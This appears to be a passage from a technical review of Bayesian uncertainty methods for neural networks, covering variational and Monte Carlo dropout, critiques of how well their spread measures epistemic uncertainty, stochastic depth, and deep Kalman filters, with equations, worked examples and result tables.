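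One option is to treat only the multipliers $s$ as uncertain and give them their own prior. Inference about $s$ is then valid, but the weights $\theta$, which far outnumber the multipliers, are fitted as ordinary parameters with no penalty, so the network may overfit.

Ordinary dropout with a normal prior over the weights has the same difficulty, since it puts each weight at one of two exact values. Earlier work dealt with this by adding a little noise to those values or by restricting the prior to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same limit once one subtracts a constant that grows to infinity. They called the result a quasi-KL divergence. It can be used for training, but the resulting objective is no longer a bound on the log-likelihood of the data.

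In their simplest example, the true distribution is a two-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The best approximation on a line follows the direction with the larger spread and has a standard deviation of 2, so it misses all the uncertainty in the other direction.

### Why the method can still work

Hron and colleagues explained the good empirical results by interpreting variational dropout as a form of penalised maximum likelihood. Training still balances fit against a penalty, and both are well defined when the noise is independent. The penalty depends only on the ratio of a weight's squared mean to its variance, and always falls as that ratio falls. It therefore pushes means towards zero and noise up, while the log-likelihood counteracts this for weights that matter to the fit.

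This interpretation puts the method alongside the lasso, a classical technique that penalises the absolute size of weights and sets many of them to zero. It explains the pruning without a posterior. It also makes dividing the penalty by 3 legitimate, because without the Bayesian reading the penalty has no correct strength, and a user can choose whatever works on held-out data. However, the noise then has no guaranteed meaning, so a noise level chosen for accuracy may not give calibrated probabilities.

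The 2017 paper also suggested why the original experiments had not produced sparse networks. If a weight's noise is always proportional to its mean, the penalty reaches its minimum only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, whereas a mean of zero is enough if the noise has its own parameter. This is probably only part of the reason, because Molchanov and colleagues also got sparse networks from the original form once they removed the cap and corrected the formula for the penalty. Training that way was slower and removed fewer weights.

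### Proper priors

The most direct repair is to replace the log-uniform prior with a normal one. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a version in which each weight has a normal prior around zero and training also learns that prior's width. With the best width for each weight, the penalty works out at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

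This doesn't depend on $\theta$ either. It is 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 2.31 at $\alpha = 0.01$, compared with 1.16 and 2.93 under the log-uniform prior, so training should behave in much the same way. The drawback of this repair is that the prior is no longer fixed before the data come in. Molchanov and colleagues had considered it an advantage that the log-uniform prior has nothing to fit, since fitting a prior to the data can cause overfitting.

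Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoided both objections with a design that uses a standard normal prior. Each weight is normally distributed with mean $z_i\mu_{ij}$ and its own variance $\sigma_{ij}^2$. The multiplier $z_i$ is shared, as in dropout, but the separate variances mean the weights are not confined to a line. The multipliers come from a flexible distribution learned by another network, so the weights can depend on one another in complicated ways. In one illustration, as an image of a handwritten 3 was gradually rotated, an ordinary LeNet became highly confident in wrong digits, while their network's confidence fell sharply.

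Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried to repair the correlated version. They combined a normal prior with noise that is correlated across all the inputs of a layer, and argued that this stops the distribution from collapsing onto a set of zero volume. The argument does not seem to work, because their formula still multiplies all the weights leaving an input by one random number. Those weights still lie on a line, however the random numbers for different inputs are related. Their final objective is well defined only because it omits the part of the penalty for dependence between columns of weights, and without that part it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. They reported better accuracy, uncertainty estimates and detection of unfamiliar inputs than other variational methods, but their theoretical argument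 does not seem to support those results.

### Learning ordinary dropout rates

Concrete dropout, the method of Gal and colleagues, goes back to switching units on and off but learns the rate for each layer. For a layer with $K$ inputs and weight matrix $M$, the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

where $l$ sets the width of the prior. The entropy $H(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the second term pulls the rate towards one half, and more strongly in wider layers. As data accumulate, the log-likelihood pulls it towards zero.

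Gradient descent needs smooth functions, and a switch is not smooth. Gal and colleagues replaced it with a value between 0 and 1, computed from a random number $u$ spread evenly over the same range:

$$\tilde{z} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{t}\Bigl[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Bigr]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a value near 1 switches the unit off. With $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, drawing $u = 0.5$ gives about 0.000001 and $u = 0.9$ gives 0.9997. The result is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it changes smoothly with $p$.

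On artificial data from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 with ten points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty shrank and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1, as they should with more data.

Concrete dropout had mixed results on real data. In a network that labels every pixel of a road scene, it raised the standard overlap score from 67.2 to 67.4 and brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies than a hand-tuned rate did. On nine small regression datasets, its test log-likelihood was better than that of hand-tuned dropout on four and worse on five. That result required a separate final step to fit the noise level, without which concrete dropout was better on only one dataset.

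Some hand-tuning also remained. Gal and colleagues used validation data to choose the prior's width for each regression dataset. Researchers still use the method. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) uses 25 concrete dropout layers in a model that predicts how a car's bumper beam deforms. The model's penalty is weighted by 0.001 to stop the learned rates from collapsing to trivial values.

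### Direct tests of calibration

Few studies test the calibration of variational dropout with learned rates. Gal and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because earlier work had found that Gaussian dropout performs poorly when $\alpha$ is learned. They noted that Gaussian dropout performs about as well as ordinary dropout when the rate is chosen by hand.

The closest direct test covers Gaussian dropout with a fixed rate. In *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) put noise equivalent to a dropout rate of 0.2 between the layers of several image networks. One was DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. They kept the noise on at prediction time and averaged 25 sets of probabilities for each image. They then fitted a temperature on 5,000 held-out images and measured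 a class-by-class version of ECE.

| Images | Network | Class-wise ECE | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-34 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| SVHN | DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-169 | 32.4% | 12.9% |

Averaging predictions over the noise generally gave better calibration than a single set of probabilities from the same network. It still left large calibration errors on CIFAR-100, and fitting one number to held-out data removed about half the error or more on both CIFAR datasets. These errors are averaged over classes, so they are not comparable with the top-label errors Guo and colleagues reported for similar networks.

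Laves and colleagues also proposed a measure that compares the error rate with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This does not test calibration in the usual sense. With two classes, a calibrated prediction of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time but has a rescaled entropy of 0.47, so the measure would show a large calibration error where there is none.

Because the rate was fixed, the test provides little evidence on whether the data can determine how much noise the weights should carry, which is the central idea of variational dropout. Laves and colleagues suggested choosing the rate to minimise negative log-likelihood on held-out data, much as one chooses a temperature, but they did not try it.

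## Monte Carlo dropout and whether its spread measures ignorance

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is even simpler than variational dropout. It leaves dropout on when a network trained with ordinary dropout makes predictions. Repeated predictions for the same input then differ, and the method uses their spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Whether the spread actually measures epistemic uncertainty depends on how it changes with the training data.

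### The procedure

1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay in the usual way.
2. For a new input, run the network $T$ times, switching off a fresh random set of units each time.
3. Use the average of the $T$ outputs as the prediction.
4. Use their variance as the epistemic uncertainty, and add the variance of the noise in the data to get the total.

With $\hat{y}_t(x)$ for the output of pass $t$ and $1/\tau$ for the noise variance, the mean and total variance are

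$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t(x), \qquad \hat{v}(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\hat{y}_t(x) - \hat{\mu}(x)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose four passes give 4.1, 3.5, 4.4 and 4.0, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prediction is their mean, 4.0, and the variance between passes is 0.105. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 0.355, or a standard deviation of 0.60. A classifier averages its softmax probabilities instead.

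The passes are independent, so they can run at the same time. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), who proposed the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean.

### The link to Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani claimed that training any network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each one feeds the next. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave the derivation in an appendix. For a single hidden layer it runs as follows:

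1. Start with a Gaussian process whose covariance between two inputs is an average, over random weights, of the product of a hidden unit's outputs at those inputs.
2. Replace that average with $K$ random draws. The Gaussian process becomes a network with $K$ hidden units and a normal prior on its weights.
3. Approximate the posterior with a mixture of two very narrow normal distributions for the weights leaving each unit, one around a learned value and one around zero. Drawing from this mixture is almost the same as applying dropout.
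4. Estimate the ELBO with one random draw per training example, and approximate its KL penalty by a penalty on squared weights. The result is the usual training objective for dropout with weight decay.

The match between the two objectives also ties the weight decay $\lambda$ to the model's other quantities:

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\tau}$$

where $p$ is the dropout rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $l$ a constant that sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero.

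The previous section's objection to ordinary dropout applies to the last step, since the KL divergence is undefined for exact dropout. Even without that problem, the derivation would show only that training is a search for the best member of a particular family of distributions. It gives no bound on how far that member is from the true posterior.

### The first experiments

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on ten regression datasets against two other approximations for Bayesian networks, an earlier form of variational inference and probabilistic backpropagation. MC dropout had the lowest test NLL on all ten. These are five of them:

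| Test NLL | Examples | Variational inference | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 3.43 | 1.63 | 1.55 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 2.90 | 2.57 | 2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 3.39 | 3.16 | 3.04 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| Song release year | 515,345 | 3.62 | 3.60 | 3.59 |

This is weaker evidence about the spread than it seems. The dropout rates were only 0.05 or 0.005, and Gal and Ghahramani chose the noise level $\tau$ by its log-likelihood on validation data. When they repeated the Boston experiment without dropout, the NLL was 2.59, so most of the improvement over variational inference on that dataset did not come from dropout. NLL also improves with accuracy, and they did not measure coverage.

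A second experiment used the spread to make decisions. A simulated agent moved around a small world, gaining reward for red circles and losing it for green ones. The standard agent usually took the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. The dropout agent used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of values from the posterior and takes the best action under it, with a single dropout pass serving as each draw. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the standard agent. But it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attributed to its still sampling random moves. An agent whose uncertainty shrank with experience would have made fewer random moves over time.

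Monte Carlo dropout is appealing largely because it works with existing networks, but some networks tolerate dropout badly at prediction time. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 small language models to judge statements true or false. Ten lost accuracy with dropout on at a rate of 0.1. The worst-affected model fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. However, Caiado and Hahsler scored each of the 100 passes separately, and averaging them first might have recovered some of the loss. The test set also had only 200 items.

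### Copying the dataset

In simple cases, one can calculate how fast epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. If a quantity is measured with noise of standard deviation 1 and the prior is too wide to matter, the exact posterior for its mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observations, which is 0.10 at 100 observations and 0.05 at 400. Researchers now test whether new methods show this shrinkage. For example, *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) trains a classifier on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10 and checks that its epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set falls.

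Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that MC dropout can fail this test. Let $W$ be the random choice of units to keep, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on one example and $\mathcal{R}$ a penalty on the weights $\theta$. Training looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{W,\,(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(x,y \mid \theta, W) + \mathcal{R}(\theta)\bigr]$$

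The expectation is an average over the dataset $D$. Copying every example a thousand times doesn't change the average, so the best weights and the spread of the predictions stay the same. The lemma holds for any architecture and any loss, but it assumes that the dropout rate and the penalty stay fixed and that training reaches the minimum.

Osband and colleagues conceded that the lemma is somewhat contrived. But new measurements can leave the spread unchanged too, and this is harder to defend than ignoring copies, which contain no new information. If a network only has to estimate a mean under squared loss, the best weights depend on the data only through their average. Adding four hundred new observations with the same average as the first hundred would therefore leave the spread unchanged.

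This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. If the agent uses dropout for Thompson sampling, all the units estimating the better machine's value will sometimes be switched off at once, and the agent may then pick the worse machine. With ten such units and a dropout rate of 0.5, this happens about once in a thousand choices, however long the agent has played. Its losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of choices, whereas with a reasonable posterior they grow only with the logarithm of that number. Osband and colleagues also tried dropout on harder exploration problems, and it failed on the larger ones even after they tuned the rate.

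### What sets the size of the spread

In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) worked out what does determine the spread in the simplest case, a network that adds up $K$ weights, each switched off with probability $p$. If training minimises the squared error and all the weights end up equal, the variance of the output is

$$\text{Var}[f] = \frac{K\,p(1-p)\,\bar{y}^2}{\bigl(K(1-p)+p\bigr)^2}$$

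where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the training data. Neither the number of observations nor their noise appears in the formula. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with 500 weights and 3,200 observations averaging 10. The last column gives the exact posterior for the same problem, again with a wide prior.

| Dropout rate | Noise in the data | Spread by the formula | Measured spread | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
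| 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

All values are standard deviations. At a rate of 0.2, the formula's spread is about 13 times too wide for the cleaner data and 1.3 times too wide for the noisier data. Verdoja and Kyrki attributed the differences between formula and measurement to sampling noise, but they ran a million passes, which leaves almost none. Unequal weights are a likelier cause, because they increase the variance even when their total stays the same.

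The formula also has two consequences that make little sense for a measure of ignorance. Quadrupling the number of weights roughly halves the spread, which is what quadrupling the data should do. And the spread is proportional to the size of the output, so it depends on the units of measurement. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the same network's spread is 0.22 degrees when it predicts a temperature of 10 degrees Celsius, but 6.3 kelvins when it predicts that temperature as 283 kelvins.

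Adding an offset to the last layer of this simple model makes the spread disappear, even with ten observations. The offset can represent the mean by itself, so training sets every weight to zero. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same result in a larger, non-linear network trained on a constant plus noise. Without the offset, that network's spread again grew with the dropout rate and the size of the output. They suggested limiting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since later layers can weaken the spread's dependence on output size.

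### Tuning the rate and the weight decay

The natural reply to the lemma is that nobody should hold the dropout rate and weight decay fixed while the data grow.

Gal and Ghahramani's formula implies that the weight decay should fall in proportion to $1/N$ if the prior stays the same, as Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Anyone who follows the derivation would therefore halve the weight decay when doubling the dataset, and the lemma would no longer apply. But in the simple model, this moves the spread in the wrong direction, because weaker decay lets the weights grow and larger weights increase the spread.

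Changing the dropout rate, as Gal and colleagues do with concrete dropout, works better. In Verdoja and Kyrki's model with 500 weights and an output of 10, dropout would match the exact posterior's standard deviation of 0.10 at 100 observations with a rate of 4.8%, and its standard deviation of 0.05 at 400 observations with a rate of 1.2%. With 2,000 weights, the rates would have to be 16.7% and 4.8%.

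Tuning the dropout rate therefore resolves the problem raised in the lemma, because the distribution then depends on how much data there is. But it does not guarantee a spread of the right size for every input. If a network of 500 weights predicts 10 for some inputs and 5 for others, and has 100 observations of each, the first group needs a rate of 4.8% and the second 16.7%, so no single rate gives the right spread for both.

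Learning the dropout rate during training also leaves a practical problem. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a model of car crashes had 18 learned dropout rates, all starting at 0.05. Some approached 0.5 early. The model's predictions on validation data were most accurate at epoch 30, but the rates were still changing after that. A user who keeps the most accurate version therefore gets dropout rates that had not settled.

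Real networks can also behave better than the lemma suggests, even at a fixed dropout rate. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained ten versions of a chest X-ray classifier on datasets ranging from about 138 to 137,593 images, always with a dropout rate of 0.1. More data lowered the average spread at every stage of training. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because new images, unlike copies, can change what the network learns.

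However, the spread also changed during training, although the data stayed the same. In every version it fell for the first 20 to 30 epochs and then rose until training ended at epoch 150, closely following the validation loss. That makes it a useful warning of overfitting, since it rose even while the predictions stayed close to 0 or 1. But a posterior depends only on the model and the data, so it should not widen with more training.

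### A posterior made of points

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. They tested it on a regression problem with a known exact posterior. The true curve was a weighted sum of ten bumps at fixed positions. The weights were normally distributed, and the observation noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. Dropout either keeps each weight at its fitted value or sets it to zero, so the approximate posterior consists of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ points. None of these points matched the true weights, so the approximation gave the true weights a probability of zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite, compared with 3.2 for independent normal distributions and 0.8 for the best normal approximation they tried.

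The infinite divergence does not by itself show that the approximation is poor. Any finite set of points has an infinite divergence from a continuous distribution, even a thousand samples drawn from the exact posterior, which would give excellent predictions.

Their objection to where the points lie is more serious. Once training has fixed the ten weights, dropout produces all the other points by setting some of those weights to zero, however precisely the data determine each one. If the data show that a weight is 2.00, give or take 0.01, dropout still sets it to zero in some passes. Le Folgoc and colleagues called the resulting clusters of predictions a design artefact.

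They proposed another reading of the method, in which the model has two sets of unknowns, the weights and the on-off switches attached to them. MC dropout fits a single value for each weight but draws the switches from their prior, which it never updates on the data. This reading explains the duplication lemma, because adding data does not narrow the distribution of the switches.

### Gaps in the data

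Epistemic uncertainty should also be larger where there are no observations. Foong and colleagues proved that MC dropout cannot always achieve this in a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output their input $a_i$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. If dropout does not apply to the inputs, the variance of the output is

$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[b]$$

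where $w_i$ are the output weights and $b$ is the offset. Each $a_i$ is a linear function of the input, so every term in the sum is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Between any two inputs, the variance can therefore never exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends. If the network is confident about two clusters of data, it must be confident everywhere on a straight line between them, however wide the gap. No choice of dropout rate, prior or training method can change this.

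Deeper networks can in principle represent almost any pattern of variance, but in experiments by Foong and colleagues, training did not produce the right one. They compared MC dropout with exact inference in the Gaussian process that a very wide network approaches. Between clusters of data, the spread from MC dropout was often too small by a factor of ten, and adding layers did not help.

They then used measurements from a ship's propulsion system to test whether the spread could guide data collection. Each model started with five labelled examples and made 50 requests, each for the label it was most uncertain about. The table compares the root-mean-square errors with those from requesting labels at random. The errors are scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1.

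| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Requesting labels for the most uncertain points cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. It tripled the error for MC dropout with one hidden layer and made little difference with more layers. MC dropout missed many clusters of data because its spread stayed high in clusters from which it had already taken many examples. Osband and colleagues had described the same failure of the spread to shrink.

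Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found a similar problem in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve between −1.3 and 1.3, with a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. They compared a dropout network, with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15, to a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. The intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the data, while those of MC dropout kept nearly the same width throughout.

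The same thing happened in two dimensions, with training points only outside a circle. MC dropout's variance was as low inside the circle as outside it, although its errors inside were large. Djupskås and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, numbers they chose to give the two similar accuracy on the training data.

Results also varied with the random starting weights. Over 100 starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.16. When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks from different starts, the uncertainty widened in the gap, and its shape was closer to the Bayesian one when they trained without dropout. The useful information thus came from the disagreement between networks rather than from dropout. They tested small artificial problems with one fixed dropout rate, and wrote that rejecting the method outright would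 take further experiments.

### Randomising whole layers

Recent variants apply the same idea to larger parts of a network. Stochastic depth, a training method from 2016 for ResNets and similar networks, drops a block's entire correction $F_l(x_l)$ to its input $x_l$ at random:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l\,F_l(x_l), \qquad b_l = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) kept this randomness at prediction time, so each pass used a network of a different depth. Their theoretical argument follows Gal and Ghahramani's, and they acknowledged that the KL divergence is ill-posed here too. They described ordinary training with weight decay as a practical proxy for maximising the ELBO.

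They compared the method with MC dropout on three object detectors, using COCO, a large set of photographs of everyday scenes. Detection accuracy is a standard score from 0 to 1. The ranking score is the average accuracy as one discards more of the most uncertain detections.

| Detector | Method | Detection accuracy | ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | MC dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
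| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | MC dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | MC dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

Stochastic depth ranked detections better on all three detectors, with slightly lower accuracy, and had a lower ECE on two. The RT-DETRx results give the fairest comparison because only they use the same dropout rate, layers and confidence threshold for both methods. On that detector, the gain in calibration was small. Müller and colleagues also chose each method's best settings on the same images they used for these scores, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

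### Ranking likely errors

Even when the spread is the wrong size, it can rank predictions by how doubtful they are if it tends to be larger for wrong predictions than for right ones. Hauke and colleagues measured how much the spread adds to the classifier's ordinary confidence on their X-ray images. Confidence alone ranked a wrong prediction as more doubtful than a right one 74% of the time. Adding the spread from 30 passes raised this to 77%, a modest gain with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

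How they presented the information mattered more. They gave the classifier's results to an AI agent that could either accept a finding or refer it for further checks. The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when it saw the raw probabilities and spreads, and 79% when it instead saw a simple warning flag computed from them. On the half of the findings with the larger spreads, the share that the agent wrongly accepted fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Part of that fall came from caution, since the agent referred 84% of these findings instead of 66%. But the error rate among those it accepted also fell, from about 25% to 17%.

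Hauke and colleagues fitted an error detector and chose its threshold on validation data, much as one fits a temperature, so the flag did not rely on the spread measuring what the theory says it measures. The threshold's reliability depends on how closely the validation data match the cases in use, and all their images came from one hospital.

A small spread also doesn't prove that an input is familiar. Müller and colleagues ran their detectors on COCO-O, which contains the same kinds of objects in bad weather, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Detection accuracy fell sharply as the images became less like the training photographs, but with both MC dropout and stochastic depth, the entropy of the averaged predictions rose only slightly.

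## Deep Kalman filters: uncertainty about a hidden state

A deep Kalman filter represents uncertainty about a hidden state that changes over time, such as a vehicle's position or a patient's health, whereas dropout methods represent uncertainty about a network's weights. Deep Kalman filters build on the classical Kalman filter, whose stated uncertainty is exactly right when its assumptions hold.

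### The classical Kalman filter

Rudolf Kálmán published his filter in 1960, and engineers have used it since in navigation, GPS and weather models. It estimates a hidden state $z_t$ from noisy readings $x_t$. In the simplest case the state is a single number that drifts at random:

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t, \quad \epsilon_t \sim N(0, Q) \qquad\qquad x_t = z_t + \eta_t, \quad \eta_t \sim N(0, R)$$

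Here $Q$ is the variance of the process noise, the random change in the state between readings, and $R$ is the variance of the measurement noise. Let $m$ be the current estimate and $P$ its variance. The state may drift before the next reading, so the variance first rises to $P+Q$. The filter then moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction $K$, the gain:

$$K = \frac{P+Q}{P+Q+R}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = m + K(x_t - m), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)(P+Q)$$

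Suppose an estimate of 10 has variance 4, the process noise has variance 1, and a reading of 14 has noise with variance 5. The process noise raises the estimate's variance to 5 before the reading, so the gain is 5/(5+5) = 0.5. The estimate moves halfway to the reading, to 12, and its variance falls to 2.5.

The variance does not depend on the value of the reading. A reading of 100 would move the estimate to 55 and still leave the variance at 2.5, even though the model predicted a reading of about 10 with a standard deviation of 3.2. If readings keep arriving, the variance settles at 1.79, whatever their values. That figure is correct if the assumed noise and laws of motion are correct, but the calculation does not test those assumptions.

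A reading also carries information about earlier states. After the reading of 14, the best estimate of the *previous* state rises from 10 to 11.6, and its variance falls from 4 to 2.4. Filtering estimates a state from the readings so far, while smoothing uses the whole sequence.

The full method uses matrices to handle states and readings with many components, and it can include the effect of known actions such as steering. If every relationship is linear and all the noise is normal, the posterior over the state is also normal, and the filter computes it exactly.

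### Replacing the formulas with networks

Many systems are not linear. Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015), in *Deep Kalman Filters*, wanted to model patients' health over several years of medical records, where nobody knows the right equations. They kept the structure of the classical model and let neural networks supply its functions:

$$z_1 \sim N(0, I)$$
$$z_t \sim N\bigl(G(z_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, \Delta_t),\ S(z_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, \Delta_t)\bigr)$$
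$$x_t \sim \Pi\bigl(F(z_t)\bigr)$$

The action $u_{t-1}$ might be a prescription, and $\Delta_t$ is the time since the previous reading. The network $G$ predicts the next state, $S$ gives the variance of each component of that state, and $F$ turns the state into the parameters of a distribution $\Pi$ over readings. For black-and-white images, for example, $F$ outputs the probability that each pixel is white. The model reduces to the classical filter when $G$ and $F$ are linear, $S$ is constant, and the readings have normally distributed noise.

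Letting the variance depend on the state makes the model more expressive. For example, it can represent a stable patient as more predictable than an unstable one, or a drug as having uncertain effects.

Because a deep Kalman filter replaces linear functions with neural networks, its exact posterior no longer has a formula. A linear function of a normal variable is normal, so the classical filter only has to track a mean and a variance. A non-linear function of a normal variable can have a distribution of any shape. Suppose a state has a standard normal prior and an instrument measures its square with a little noise. After a reading of 4, the state is probably near 2 or near −2, and no single normal distribution describes that well. With a neural network at every step, computing the posterior would mean integrating over every possible sequence of states.

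### The recognition network and the training objective

Krishnan and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a recognition network that takes the readings and actions as input and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each state. The same network is used for every sequence, so estimating a new patient's states takes only one pass through it.

Training maximises the ELBO, with the states as the unknown quantities. Because each state depends directly only on the one before it, the bound splits into one set of terms per time step:

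$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x_t \mid z_t)] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(z_1)\,\|\,p(z_1)\bigr) - \sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{t-1})}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, u_{t-1})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

All the $q$ distributions also depend on the readings and actions. The first sum rewards states from which the observation network can reproduce the readings. The KL terms penalise states that the transition network would not have predicted. Both distributions in each KL term are normal, so the term has an exact formula. Using this formula gives much less noisy gradients than estimating the term by sampling.

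One pass of training goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of sequences with their actions.
2. Run the recognition network to get a mean and variance for each state.
3. Draw each state at random from its distribution.
4. Run the observation network on the drawn states to get the log-likelihood of the readings, and the transition network to get the KL terms.
5. Compute the gradient of the bound with respect to the weights of all the networks, and update them together.

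The KL terms also affect how much process noise the model learns. Suppose the transition network predicts a state of 10 with variance 1, and the recognition network estimates the same state as 12 with variance 0.5. The KL penalty is 2.10. It would be lowest, at 1.10, if the transition variance were 4.5, which is the squared gap between the means plus the recognition network's variance. The learned process noise therefore depends on how far the two networks disagree. The calculation doesn't use the true states, so a poor recognition network can distort the process noise.

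### Why later readings matter

Krishnan and colleagues compared four recognition networks that differ in what they use to estimate the state at time $t$:

| Name | Readings used | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| q-INDEP | The current one | Ordinary layers |
| q-LR | The current one and its two neighbours | Ordinary layers |
| q-RNN | All readings up to time $t$ | Recurrent, reading forwards |
| q-BRNN | The whole sequence | Recurrent, reading in both directions |

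A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward.

They also proved which inputs the exact posterior requires. If the previous state $z_{t-1}$ is known, earlier readings add nothing, because they bear on $z_t$ only through that state. Later readings still matter:

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_1, \dots, x_T) = p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_t, \dots, x_T)$$

*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) showed that leaving out later readings makes the ELBO train the network towards the wrong distribution, even for a filter that will not have those readings in live use. Without them, the correct distribution is an average of the posteriors that all possible futures would produce, which is wider because those posteriors have different means. The ELBO instead trains the network towards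 their geometric average, which does not widen in this way.

In the worked example, the state had a variance of 4 before the reading of 14. Any next reading would reduce the variance of that earlier state to 2.4, though the revised estimate would depend on the reading. Even if the rest of the model were correct, a recognition network that doesn't see the next reading would learn to give a variance of 2.4 instead of 4, so its 90% intervals would contain only about 80% of the true states.

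Bayer and colleagues note that the problem disappears when the state evolves without noise or when the current reading is enough to determine it. They tested models of traffic flow, handwritten digits and the motion of aerial vehicles, and found that giving the recognition network all the relevant inputs improved predictions several steps ahead.

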